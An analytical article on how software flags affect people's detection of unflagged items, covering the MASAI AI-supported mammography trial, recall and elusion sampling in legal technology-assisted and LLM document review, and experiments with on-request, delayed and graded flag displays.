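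The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The score determined how many people read the mammogram and whether the AI's marks were available. The last column shows the cancers found among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, as Lång and colleagues report:

| Score | Share of women | Readers | Marks available | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | Yes | 30 |
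| 10 | 7% | Two | Yes | 208 |

Readers saw the AI score from the start. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the marks stayed hidden until the reader turned them on at the end of the reading. Readers were told to call back the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false. They called back only 39% of these women, so they did not simply follow the AI.

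Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet*, after at least two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier counts:

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
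| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The main question was whether AI-supported screening would lead to many more interval cancers, since it used 44% fewer readings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The results are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is narrowly within the limit.

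Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and some of those cancers were probably invisible at screening. The statistically significant rise in sensitivity (p = 0.031) is better evidence that readers missed fewer cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 centimetres (38 against 48) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59), although the researchers did not test these differences.

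Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had found 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, 4.6 points above the control group's. The fall in interval cancers added another 2.1 points. Of the 76 extra cancers, some would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial covered only one round of screening, so it can't show how many fell into each category.

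### What the trial does not separate

MASAI compared two complete screening arrangements. The AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, and its readers also saw a risk score and, in some cases, marks. The trial shows that this combination worked well, but not how much each part contributed.

The risk score is a flag on the whole case, and a low score works as an all-clear. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew the risk was low and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. Readers who demand more evidence in low-score cases will also tend to miss more of the few cancers among them, so any extra misses there would be partly intended.

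Lång and colleagues concluded that AI did not seem to have caused harmful automation bias, because the rate of false alarms did not rise. This is evidence that readers did not follow false flags too readily, but it is weak evidence on whether they missed cancers that the AI had not flagged. Missing those cancers would tend to lower the false alarm rate, if it changed the rate at all.

Lobular cancers, which can be subtle on mammograms, were the only main type that readers found less often with AI than without it (31 against 40). AI that often failed to flag them could explain this. But the difference could also be due to chance, since one type out of several may well go against the trend. Hernström and colleagues also cite a study that did not find lower AI scores for lobular cancers.

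### How large could the loss have been?

Koch and colleagues' Norwegian data give an idea of how many cancers the AI leaves unflagged that readers would find without it. Two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, and researchers later ran the version of the software used in MASAI on the same images. Of the 949 cancers that the radiologists found, 880 scored 10, 43 scored 8 or 9, and 26 (2.7%) scored 1 to 7. In a sample of 126 cancers that scored 10, the AI marked every tumour correctly.

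If the Swedish cancers were similar, about 7 of the 262 that the control group found would have had low scores. Even if readers with AI had missed all seven, and also every cancer with a score of 8 or 9 (perhaps because the marks were in the wrong place), they would have missed only about 19 cancers. The AI group found 76 more cancers than the control group overall, so it could have missed a large share of the unflagged cancers and still found many more in total.

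There is no sign of such a large loss. Among the first 80,000 women, readers found 203 cancers in the control group. If the share with low scores was the same as in Norway, five or six of those cancers would have had low scores. Readers in the AI group found six low-scoring cancers. But these numbers are too small to show whether AI halved or doubled the number that readers found. The comparison is also valid only if the two countries' cancers and readers were alike.

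A flagger that misses more cancers could do more harm. In the British trial of 50 readers, missing flags from the older CAD could have led readers to miss about a tenth of all cancers. This helps explain why CAD brought no clear gain in practice while the AI in MASAI did, even if readers respond to missing flags in the same way with both systems.

The loss could also grow as radiologists gain experience with AI. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more. More trust could help them act on high scores but also make them search low-score mammograms less carefully. Lång and colleagues warn of over-reliance on AI over time. The radiologists in MASAI kept reading without AI in about half their sessions, which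 may have preserved habits they would lose if AI scored every mammogram.

### A trial that would isolate the loss

To isolate the effect of showing flags, researchers would run the AI on every mammogram and use its scores to assign one or two readers in the same way for all women. In one group, readers would see the scores and marks. In the other, the software would record them but hide them from readers, whose worklists would not reveal who had a high score. The researchers could then compare how many unflagged cancers readers found in each group. A third group, in which readers saw the scores but not the marks, would separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks.

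In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, so its flags could not have distracted or reassured them during the first reading. Cases above a set AI score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out. The study had no comparison group in which radiologists saw the flags, so it did not measure the effect of hiding them.

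Data from MASAI could partly answer this question. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms, so they don't know which of those 262 cancers it would have left unflagged. But they planned to store the trial's mammograms for reanalysis with newer software. Running the original version on the control group's mammograms would show how many cancers with low AI scores the readers found without AI. If readers in the AI group had found fewer of these, the cause could be the reassuring score or the lack of a second reader, since only one reader examined each low-score mammogram.

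A new trial would have to be very large. At the Norwegian rate, readers without flags would find about one low-score cancer for every 7,400 women screened. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that number, researchers would need roughly 360,000 women in each group, making the whole trial nearly seven times the size of MASAI. Fewer women would be enough if, as in CADET II, one reader with flags and another without examined each woman's mammogram, because both readers would then face the same cancers. Two people would also still examine every mammogram.

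## Legal discovery and the sampling of unflagged documents

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the case, a process called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails. Lawyers call a document responsive if it fits the other side's request, and researchers usually call it relevant. Lawyers used to find these documents by reading everything or by searching for keywords. Many now use technology-assisted review, in which software predicts which documents are relevant.

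The predictions work as flags, because people read the documents that the software ranks highly and leave most of the others unopened. A mammogram reader sees the whole image and may still notice an unmarked tumour, but a relevant email goes unnoticed if nobody opens it. The missed email may also never come to light, whereas a missed tumour may be found later as an interval cancer. The main problem is therefore to estimate how many relevant documents are left in the unread pile, and the usual solution is to read a random sample of it. Sampling would work just as well for unflagged prescriptions, lines of code or steps in a plan.

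### From labelled examples to an unread pile

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe how these reviews work. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells software for them. The older method has two stages:

1. Lawyers read some of the documents and label each one relevant or not relevant.
2. The software learns which features of the text go with each label and predicts the labels of other documents.
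3. Lawyers label a separate random set, and compare their labels with the predictions. If the two differ too much, they label more examples and try again.
4. The software scores the whole collection. People read the documents above a cut-off and set the others aside.

A newer method, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. As people review documents, the software re-ranks the unread ones and gives reviewers those most likely to be relevant. The team stops when it is finding few relevant documents.

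Large language models need no labelled examples. Lawyers describe in writing what counts as relevant, test the description on a sample, revise it, and then have the model label every document. *Beyond the Bar* tested this with GPT-4 in a live legal matter, using the kind of instructions lawyers already write for human reviewers.

### What the lawyers believed they had found

The best-known measurement of the documents a search leaves unread comes from Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, which predates all of this software. It studied keyword searches of nearly 40,000 documents that lawyers needed to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches on an IBM system called STAIRS and sent the results to the lawyer, who could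 ask for more searches. They repeated this until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough. The lawyers had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request.

Two measures describe the results:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents found / all documents found

Recall is the sensitivity of the whole review, meaning the share of all relevant documents that it retrieves. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%, although the lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents.

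Even 20% is an upper limit, because Blair and Maron estimated the number of missed relevant documents only in the parts of the unretrieved material that they sampled. They sampled where they expected to find the most, since fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests and a random sample of manageable size would have contained hardly any. They wrote that they might not have found even half of what the searches had missed. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from the unretrieved documents.

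The searches failed because people write about the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but the people involved often called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. The researchers found one device under five different names, and stopped after more than 40 hours only because they ran out of time.

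The size of the collection made this worse. Many single words retrieved over 10,000 documents, so searchers added words to shorten the list, and each added word excluded some relevant documents. Searches with four or five terms were common. In Blair and Maron's two-word example, the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of the first word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of the second, which appears in 60%. If these chances are independent, a search that requires both words finds a relevant document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12.6%.

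The lawyers didn't notice how many relevant documents the searches had missed because they saw only what was retrieved, and about four-fifths of that was relevant. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers had mistaken high precision for high recall. Precision was somewhat higher when a lawyer accepted the first set of results (85%), but the difference could be due to chance. Recall did not clearly improve when the lawyers did the searching themselves. On five requests, their recall averaged 15%, compared with 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could also be due to chance.

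The 20% figure comes from one lawsuit with two lawyers and a 1980s search system, so it is weak evidence about current software. The lawyers' mistaken confidence is more likely to recur today, because reviewers still judge a search mostly by the documents it returns.

### Estimating what was left behind

Elusion is the share of relevant documents among those that a review set aside. Suppose a review has found 4,000 relevant documents and set 100,000 aside. The team reads a random sample of 1,500 from the pile and finds that 15 are relevant. Elusion is then about 1%, which suggests that the pile contains about 1,000 relevant documents:

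recall = 4,000 / (4,000 + 0.01 × 100,000) = 80%

A different random sample might have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for elusion is about 0.56% to 1.64%, so the review missed between 560 and 1,640 documents, and recall is between 71% and 88%. To halve the interval's width, the team would have to read about four times as many documents.

An elusion of 1% sounds excellent, and people sometimes take it to mean that the review found 99% of the relevant documents. But elusion is a share of the pile and recall is a share of the relevant documents. If relevant documents are rare, a tiny share of a big pile can be most of them. Here is the same pile and the same sample with different numbers of relevant documents found:

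| Relevant documents found | Elusion | Estimated number missed | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 95% | 92–97% |
| 4,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 80% | 71–88% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 50% | 38–64% |
| 250 | 1% | 1,000 | 20% | 13–31% |

A sample with no relevant documents in it can still leave a lot of doubt about how many were missed. By a rule of thumb called the rule of three, a team that reads 300 unflagged documents and finds nothing relevant can be 95% confident that elusion, the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, is below 1% (3/300). If there are 100,000 unflagged documents, that still allows for up to 1,000 missed ones. A team that had already found 4,000 relevant documents could conclude that its recall, the share of all relevant documents it found, was at least 80%. A team that had found 250 could conclude only that its recall was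 at least 20%.

A team can also estimate recall directly by sampling the whole collection and checking how many of the sample's relevant documents the review found. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that people often misjudge how large this sample must be. The usual figure of 385 documents for a margin of error of 5 points counts only the relevant ones. If 2% of the collection is relevant, the team has to read about 19,000 documents to find that many.

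Their example shows how imprecise an estimate from a smaller sample can be. A collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones, and a sample of 1,500 from the unflagged pile includes 10 of them. Elusion is 0.67% and recall is about 67%, but the interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 as known, although it is also an estimate from a sample.

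### Relevant documents that people read and rejected

The calculation with 4,000 documents assumes that every document in the unread pile is there because the software ranked it low, and that reviewers made no mistakes on the documents they read. But reviewers can also miss a relevant document by labeling it irrelevant, and sampling the unread pile can't detect that error.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an invented example with 5 million documents:

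| | Documents | Share relevant in a sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and labelled relevant | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Read and labelled irrelevant | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the unread documents gets a recall of 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

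The example is extreme, since a review team that wrongly rejected 40% of what it threw out would be very poor. But real gaps can be large. ACEDS also describes a 2024 comparison of review tools by O'Halloran and colleagues. In five instances, samples of the unread pile gave higher estimates of recall than samples of all the groups: 94% versus 65%, 89% versus 69%, 40% versus 24%, 67% versus 42%, and 91% versus 55%. The consultant chose these instances to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how large the gap typically is.

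Sampling only the unflagged documents has another weakness, which resembles the all-clear effect in mammography. People who read the sample know that the software or a colleague has already judged these documents irrelevant, so they may be more likely to agree. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that people checking a sample not know how the review classified the documents. Mixing documents from every group makes this possible. Blair and Maron did something similar in 1985, when they had the lawyers judge the samples as if these were ordinary search results.

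### When reviewers disagree

All these estimates depend on somebody's judgement of which sampled documents are relevant, and lawyers often disagree about that. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers label relevant divided by the number that at least one labels relevant. If two reviewers each label 100 documents relevant and agree on 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The first reviewer's recall, measured against the second's labels, is only 50%, even though the first reviewer read every document.

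Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, collect figures from earlier studies on how much reviewers' judgments of documents overlap. The overlap ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 between different professional reviewers, and from 0.60 to 0.81 when one expert judged the same documents at different times. Blair and Maron's lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same documents again.

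At an overlap of 0.16, two reviewers who each label 100 documents relevant agree on about 28. Software that copied one reviewer's labels exactly would therefore score only about 28% against the other's. So a recall of 80% means finding 80% of the documents that one particular person considers relevant, and the confidence interval doesn't account for how someone else might have labelled the sample.

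This also limits how well any method can score. The organisers of a 2011 legal search evaluation, quoted by CloudNine, wrote that several teams using technology-assisted review had reached recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured".

### Was reading everything any better?

If people disagree this much, a team that reads every document will also miss a lot. Grossman and Cormack (2011) argued in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* that technology-assisted review could outperform such a team. They used data from the 2009 round of the same Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) evaluation, in which teams searched 569,034 emails for documents on set topics. Between 0.3% and 1.5% of the emails were relevant to each topic.

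Grossman and Cormack compared five technology-assisted reviews, done by two teams, with five manual reviews. One of the technology-assisted reviews had a recall of 67% and a precision of 88%, and another had a recall of 86.5% and a precision of 69%. On average, the technology-assisted reviews did better than the manual ones on recall, precision and a measure that combines the two. According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, people had to read an average of only 1.9% of the emails, or about 11,000, in the technology-assisted reviews.

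The article helped lawyers argue that leaving most documents unread could be reasonable, but it supports less than its title might suggest. Grossman and Cormack estimated how well the official TREC assessors would have done if they had manually reviewed all 569,034 emails, which nobody did. The technology-assisted results came from two of the participating teams, so they show what skilled users could do, and an ordinary law firm might do worse. In *The Information Explosion and a Great Article by Grossman and Cormack*, Durusau (2011) objected that the article did not debunk human review, because people still did the reviewing and the technology made them more effective.

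Disagreement between reviewers is a more serious problem. If the two teams understood what officially counted as relevant better than the assessors did, they would have scored higher even without better software. But according to JD Supra, Grossman and Cormack judged that only 4% of the documents the manual reviewers missed had debatable relevance, and blamed plain mistakes for most of the others. In 2026, however, they attributed most of a newer method's apparent advantage over an older one to differing ideas of relevance.

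### Deciding when to stop

A team using continuous active learning has to decide when the remaining documents are no longer worth reading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes three approaches. Some teams follow a rule of thumb, such as stopping when relevant documents become scarce. Others label a random sample beforehand and track how much of it the review has reached. Still others change the review itself to make recall easier to estimate, for example by switching to random documents partway through, which makes the search less efficient.

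Tracking a sample seems the safest, but it has a hidden bias. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) demonstrates this with a collection of N documents that are all relevant and a goal of finding half of them. The team picks n documents at random beforehand and stops the review on reaching half of these. The expected recall at that point is

½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

In a large collection, the last factor is almost exactly 1. With a sample of 20, the team stops at the tenth sampled document, and recall averages 47.6%. With a sample of 100, it averages 49.5%. The average shortfall is small, but recall varies a lot between reviews. If teams using a sample of 20 claimed to have found at least half of the documents, about 59% of them would be wrong.

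The bias arises because the team checks its progress constantly and stops the first time the sample looks good enough. Sometimes this happens too soon by chance, and the team stops before later checks can correct the impression. The same thing happens if a team draws a new sample from the unread pile every Friday and stops after the first good result. If recall is too low but each sample has a 10% chance of suggesting otherwise, the chance of at least one misleadingly good result over five Fridays is 41%. The team can avoid this by deciding to stop on other grounds and then drawing one fresh sample to measure recall.

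Some researchers doubt that recall is the right goal. The rules in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weigh the cost of reading more documents against the expected value of what they contain. In tests on patent searches and systematic reviews, these rules generally gave a better return than rules with a fixed recall target, given the costs and values the researchers assumed. The methods in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) stop the review when the documents already read contain enough information for a decision. In medical reviews of diagnostic tests, this saved a lot of reading, and in most cases the conclusions were consistent with the full evidence.

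Neither idea is easy to apply to a lawsuit. A medical reviewer wants an answer, and a twentieth study that agrees with the others adds little. In discovery, one side pays for the reading and the other wants the documents, and the side that wants them may be looking for the one email that contradicts the rest.

### Review by large language models

The most detailed recent test of language models is a June 2026 study by Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave. They reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry in two ways: a team of 24 people used active learning, and a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, a Relativity product based on a large language model. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result, and judged 73 to be relevant.

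Working back from the published percentages gives approximately these counts for the sample:

| | Active learning with reviewers | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Documents labelled relevant | 120 | 224 |
| Relevant documents found | 47 | 64 |
| Relevant documents missed | 26 | 9 |
| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |
| Elusion | 3% | 1% |

In *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website, Keeling adds that the AI review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time and the other review took 1,123 hours. The 95% confidence intervals for recall (52–75% and 78–94%) do not overlap. The first column is also a real example of low elusion with poor recall, since the review missed more than a third of the relevant documents even though only 3% of the documents it rejected were relevant.

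The review team's own check had missed this. The team sampled the unread pile, found nothing relevant and reported a recall of 100%. Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed the data and explained how both figures could come from the same review. The active learning software had shown reviewers 97% of the relevant documents, or about 71 of the 73 in the sample. The reviewers had rejected about 24 of those 71, and the other two of the 73 were in the unread pile. Roughly 4% of the documents that reviewers read and rejected were relevant, far below the 40% in the invented example, but enough to lose a third of the relevant documents.

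In this case, reviewers had looked at nearly all the missed documents. That is only weak evidence that the software worked well, because it had given the reviewers 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, which left few relevant ones for it to miss.

Cormack and Grossman argue that comparing 88% with 64% is unfair, because one figure comes from software alone and the other from software plus reviewers who could reject its choices. They calculated recall both ways for each system:

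| Who makes the final decision | Active learning | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 64% | 59.5% |
| Software | 97% | 88% |

On this comparison the language model loses its advantage. But the second row isn't quite fair either, because handing over everything the active learning software selected would mean three times as many documents as aiR labelled relevant. Cormack and Grossman also report that a version of active learning trained on just 2,000 of the reviewers' labels performed about as well as aiR. They invented that method, and Keeling published the summary on the website of the company that sells aiR, so both sides have an interest in the result. The data come from one collection and one team of reviewers, and the instructions for aiR are confidential.

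The expert's labels were not a perfect standard. After the blind review, the researchers showed the expert the AI's reasons for 151 documents that the AI had labelled relevant and the expert had not. The expert changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, and that nobody used the AI's reasons to challenge documents the expert had labelled relevant. Without a second expert, we can't tell whether the AI's reasons were correct or only persuasive. Experts often disagree with their own earlier labels, so some of the ten changes might have happened on any second reading. The researchers could have tested this by showing the expert some of the documents again without the AI's reasons.

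Other results depend even more on the people who set the standard. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026) reports a recall of 89% and a precision of 85% for aiR, measured against labels by human reviewers. These figures measure how often the AI agreed with the reviewers, so a relevant document that both overlooked does not count as a miss.

Reviewing the same material several times helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the rejected items are all irrelevant. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers screened academic papers with four procedures and never retrieved the full text of 209 records that all four had rejected. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of the 209. When the researchers checked these again, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but they could not rule out the other two from their abstracts.

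### What courts have required

American courts ask for a search that is reasonable and proportionate to the case, and no rule sets a minimum recall. In Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012), Judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve technology-assisted review, relying partly on the parties' plans to check its quality. Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common belief that a review is complete at a recall of 75% or 80%. They advise parties to agree beforehand on what to measure and, where appropriate, when to stop.

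Courts have differed on what counts as an adequate check. In City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt (2018), a federal court in Illinois called a sample of the unread documents a useful test. The same year, an order in a price-fixing case over broiler chickens required a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had labelled relevant, 500 that they had labelled irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read. A court later imposed the same sampling on Uber, which had proposed to sample only the unread documents.

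In April 2025, Judge Rukhsanah Singh did the same in a case about insulin prices. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) lists the other points in dispute, including how to train the software, when to stop and what recall to aim for. Singh was reluctant to impose the other side's methods on the company doing the review, but she found that the company's own proposal could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations", according to ACEDS, which quotes the ruling.

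In Schulte v. LinkedIn, by contrast, a 2026 decision denied disclosure to subscribers suing LinkedIn over an alleged monopoly. LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to narrow its files to 204,444 documents and planned to let aiR decide which were relevant, with people checking samples. The subscribers asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people doing the checks. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that Judge Laurel Beeler held that one side can investigate the other's search only after showing a specific deficiency in what that side produced, and that "mere speculation" is not enough.

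The order does not bind other courts, and the subscribers never objected to the AI making the final decisions. But only the producing side can measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes, so the order leaves the subscribers needing evidence that documents are missing before they can get the figures that would show how many. They could still look for gaps in other ways, such as by checking whether the emails they receive mention reports or attachments that LinkedIn did not hand over.

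An elusion estimate for aiR would also have covered only part of the search, because the keyword searches had already removed an unknown number of relevant documents. If keywords retain 50% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 70% of those, the whole process finds 35%. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study lost most of the relevant documents at the keyword stage. Beeler did order the two sides to discuss the search terms, and said the subscribers could return to court if they couldn't agree.

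Parties can avoid this sort of dispute by agreeing earlier on what must be disclosed. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises those who want such figures to write specific disclosure requirements into the agreed protocol before discovery begins. The protocol in Schulte required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so.

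## Display designs and instructions meant to protect unflagged items

Reading a sample of the unflagged items shows how many errors a review has missed, but it doesn't help reviewers miss fewer of them. Psychologists and software designers have tried to help reviewers catch more of these errors by changing when flags appear, what they look like and what reviewers know about them.

Many experiments on these designs and instructions can't show whether a change makes up for the harm that flags do to the detection of unflagged errors. Suppose reviewers find 50% of a set of unflagged errors without flags, 30% with ordinary flags and 40% with a new display. An experiment that compares only the two displays will show a gain of 10 percentage points, although half of the loss remains. An average over all errors is even less useful, because gains on flagged errors can hide the loss on unflagged ones.

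### Flags on request

With an on-request display, the software shows nothing until the reviewer clicks on a spot, so false flags can't distract the reviewer beforehand.

In 2013, Hupse and colleagues had mammogram readers search for masses without software, with ordinary marks and with an on-request system. They measured the average share of cancers found at the low false alarm rates that a screening programme can tolerate, calculated as a rescaled partial area under the curve of cancers found against false alarms. The average rose from 0.57 without software to 0.62 with the on-request system, or about 5 more cancers found in every 100. Ordinary marks did not change it.

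Samulski and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2010. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, cite both studies as evidence that people can use the software's confidence in a finding. But these overall figures combine cancers that the software found with cancers it missed, so the whole gain could come from better judgement of the cancers it found.

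In 2020, Drew and colleagues separately analyzed the targets the software missed. Students found fewer of these targets when the software used ordinary marks, but not when it showed its findings only on request. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, students searched both with and without software. Thirty of them used ordinary marks, and another 31 had to click on a spot before a text box showed the software's finding. Drew's team had suspected that people who expect marks demand more evidence before they report an unmarked item. The on-request display marks nothing in advance, so no item stands out as unmarked.

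This is the best evidence that a display can avoid the loss, because the same people also searched without software. But the experiment was small and could have missed a modest loss. The benefit was also small, and appeared only when targets were rare.

*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) reported no benefit from a similar display. More than 40 non-experts searched artificial images for clusters of calcifications. They found 67.3% of the clusters without software and 65.7% with it, and false alarms did not change significantly either. The software detected 36 of the 40 clusters in each set of images. If people normally find two-thirds of the other four, missing all four would lower the total by about 7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval includes a drop of up to 7.3. The totals are therefore consistent with no loss of detection on the unflagged clusters,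 a complete loss, or anything in between.

What participants did after clicking on a spot is more informative. These are medians per person:

| What the software had for the spot | Number available | Spots queried | Share then marked as a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct finding | 36 | 15 | 93% |
| A false finding | 200 | 10 | 71% |
| Nothing | – | 107.5 | 1.2% |

When participants clicked on a spot and the software showed nothing, they almost always moved on. This was usually right, since most of these spots were background. But anyone who clicked on one of the four unflagged clusters would have got the same false reassurance. An on-request display removes the distraction but still implies that an unflagged spot is clear. Reviewers may even find this more persuasive, because they have asked about that exact spot. It did no measurable harm to the students in Drew's experiment, but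 it could matter more to reviewers who doubt their own judgement.

### Flags after a first look

Software can also hide all its flags until the reviewer has searched without them. There is some evidence that this protects professionals against missing unflagged items. Kneusel and Mozer describe a 2004 study by Zheng's group in which marks shown together with the mammogram made radiologists find fewer of the unmarked abnormalities, while marks shown after a first reading had little effect. This suggests that the delayed marks did little harm but also didn't help much.

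*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested the two arrangements on 20 untrained volunteers. One mammogram in ten had a tumour. As in Kunar's 2017 experiments, 60% of the tumours had a box around them, 20% had a box elsewhere on the mammogram and 20% had none. When the boxes were there from the start, volunteers missed an average of 29% of the tumours. When the boxes appeared only after a first answer, which volunteers could then change, they missed 21%.

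Volunteers improved significantly only on mammograms with a misplaced box. They did no better on those without a box, and they missed 11% of the correctly boxed tumours instead of 6%. The averages may also exaggerate the benefit. Kunar's analysis gave the three kinds of mammogram equal weight, although correctly boxed tumours were the most common. If the averages did too, the delay helped volunteers find about 6 more tumours in every 100 but made them miss 3 others, for a net gain of 3 instead of 8.

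Kunar suggests that some volunteers who had answered "no" changed their answer when a box appeared, because they assumed the software had detected something they had missed. Volunteers again didn't have to locate a tumour to get credit for it, so the new answer would count as correct even if they never saw the tumour. But they should then also have raised more false alarms on healthy mammograms with a box, and the difference there was not significant. Perhaps they found more tumours because they first looked without a box to distract them.

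The result for mammograms without a box is disappointing. When boxes appear immediately, the absence of one can reassure people from the start. Delaying the boxes removes that reassurance from the first look, so people should search more carefully. Either they hurried the first look, or some of them withdrew a correct answer when no box appeared.

In 2019, Du-Crow's group used an eye tracker to test whether people rush their first look at an image when they know that software marks will follow. Kunar reports that non-experts covered less of the image in that first look than they did when they had no software, evidently because they expected help. They still found about as many of the unmarked targets as they did without software.

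Kunar argues that the lower miss rate with delayed boxes is evidence against this "safety net" effect, but the comparison was with immediate boxes. A first look, before the boxes appear, could be less thorough than an unaided search and still miss fewer items than a search with a misplaced box on the screen.

### Graded flags

An ordinary flag is either there or not, so an item just below the software's threshold looks the same as one that is almost certainly fine. A graded flag shows how suspicious each item is. In an experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, the colour of each item's outline showed how likely the item was to be a target. Du-Crow and colleagues report that non-experts found more targets with these outlines than with all-or-nothing marks.

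Kneusel and Mozer varied the darkness of the items themselves. People had 15 seconds to find ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits. Simulated classifiers, made deliberately poor, gave each digit a probability of being a 2, and the display made likelier digits darker. An all-or-nothing version showed every digit above a probability of 0.5 as dark and the rest as pale. In a test with 41 people, graded shading helped them find more 2s than all-or-nothing shading did, and all-or-nothing shading helped little.

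In this task, the closest equivalent of an unflagged error is a 2 that the classifier rated as unlikely, so the display showed it faintly. If graded shading had made people miss these 2s, they should have started faster than people without shading and then fallen behind once mostly faint targets were left. This pattern did not appear in another experiment with the same task. With the weakest useful classifier, people with graded shading found eight of the ten targets in 10.7 seconds, against 11.4 seconds without shading. The researchers advise caution about this difference because they found it only after trying several comparisons.

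People in that task knew there were always ten targets, so they had a reason to keep looking. In a further experiment, 31 people searched for up to two targets and decided for themselves when to stop. Better classifiers led to fewer misses when there were two targets, and random shading seemed to do some harm. However, a buzzer sounded whenever someone missed a target, and few real reviewers get such prompt feedback. Kneusel and Mozer did not count the faint targets separately, so the evidence for graded flags is still mainly about overall performance.

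### Warnings, messages and disclosure

The simplest measure is to tell reviewers that the software misses things. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) first tested a mild warning. Twenty volunteers read that the software's marks greatly help people find cancer, and another 20 read that the marks were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ significantly in misses or false alarms.

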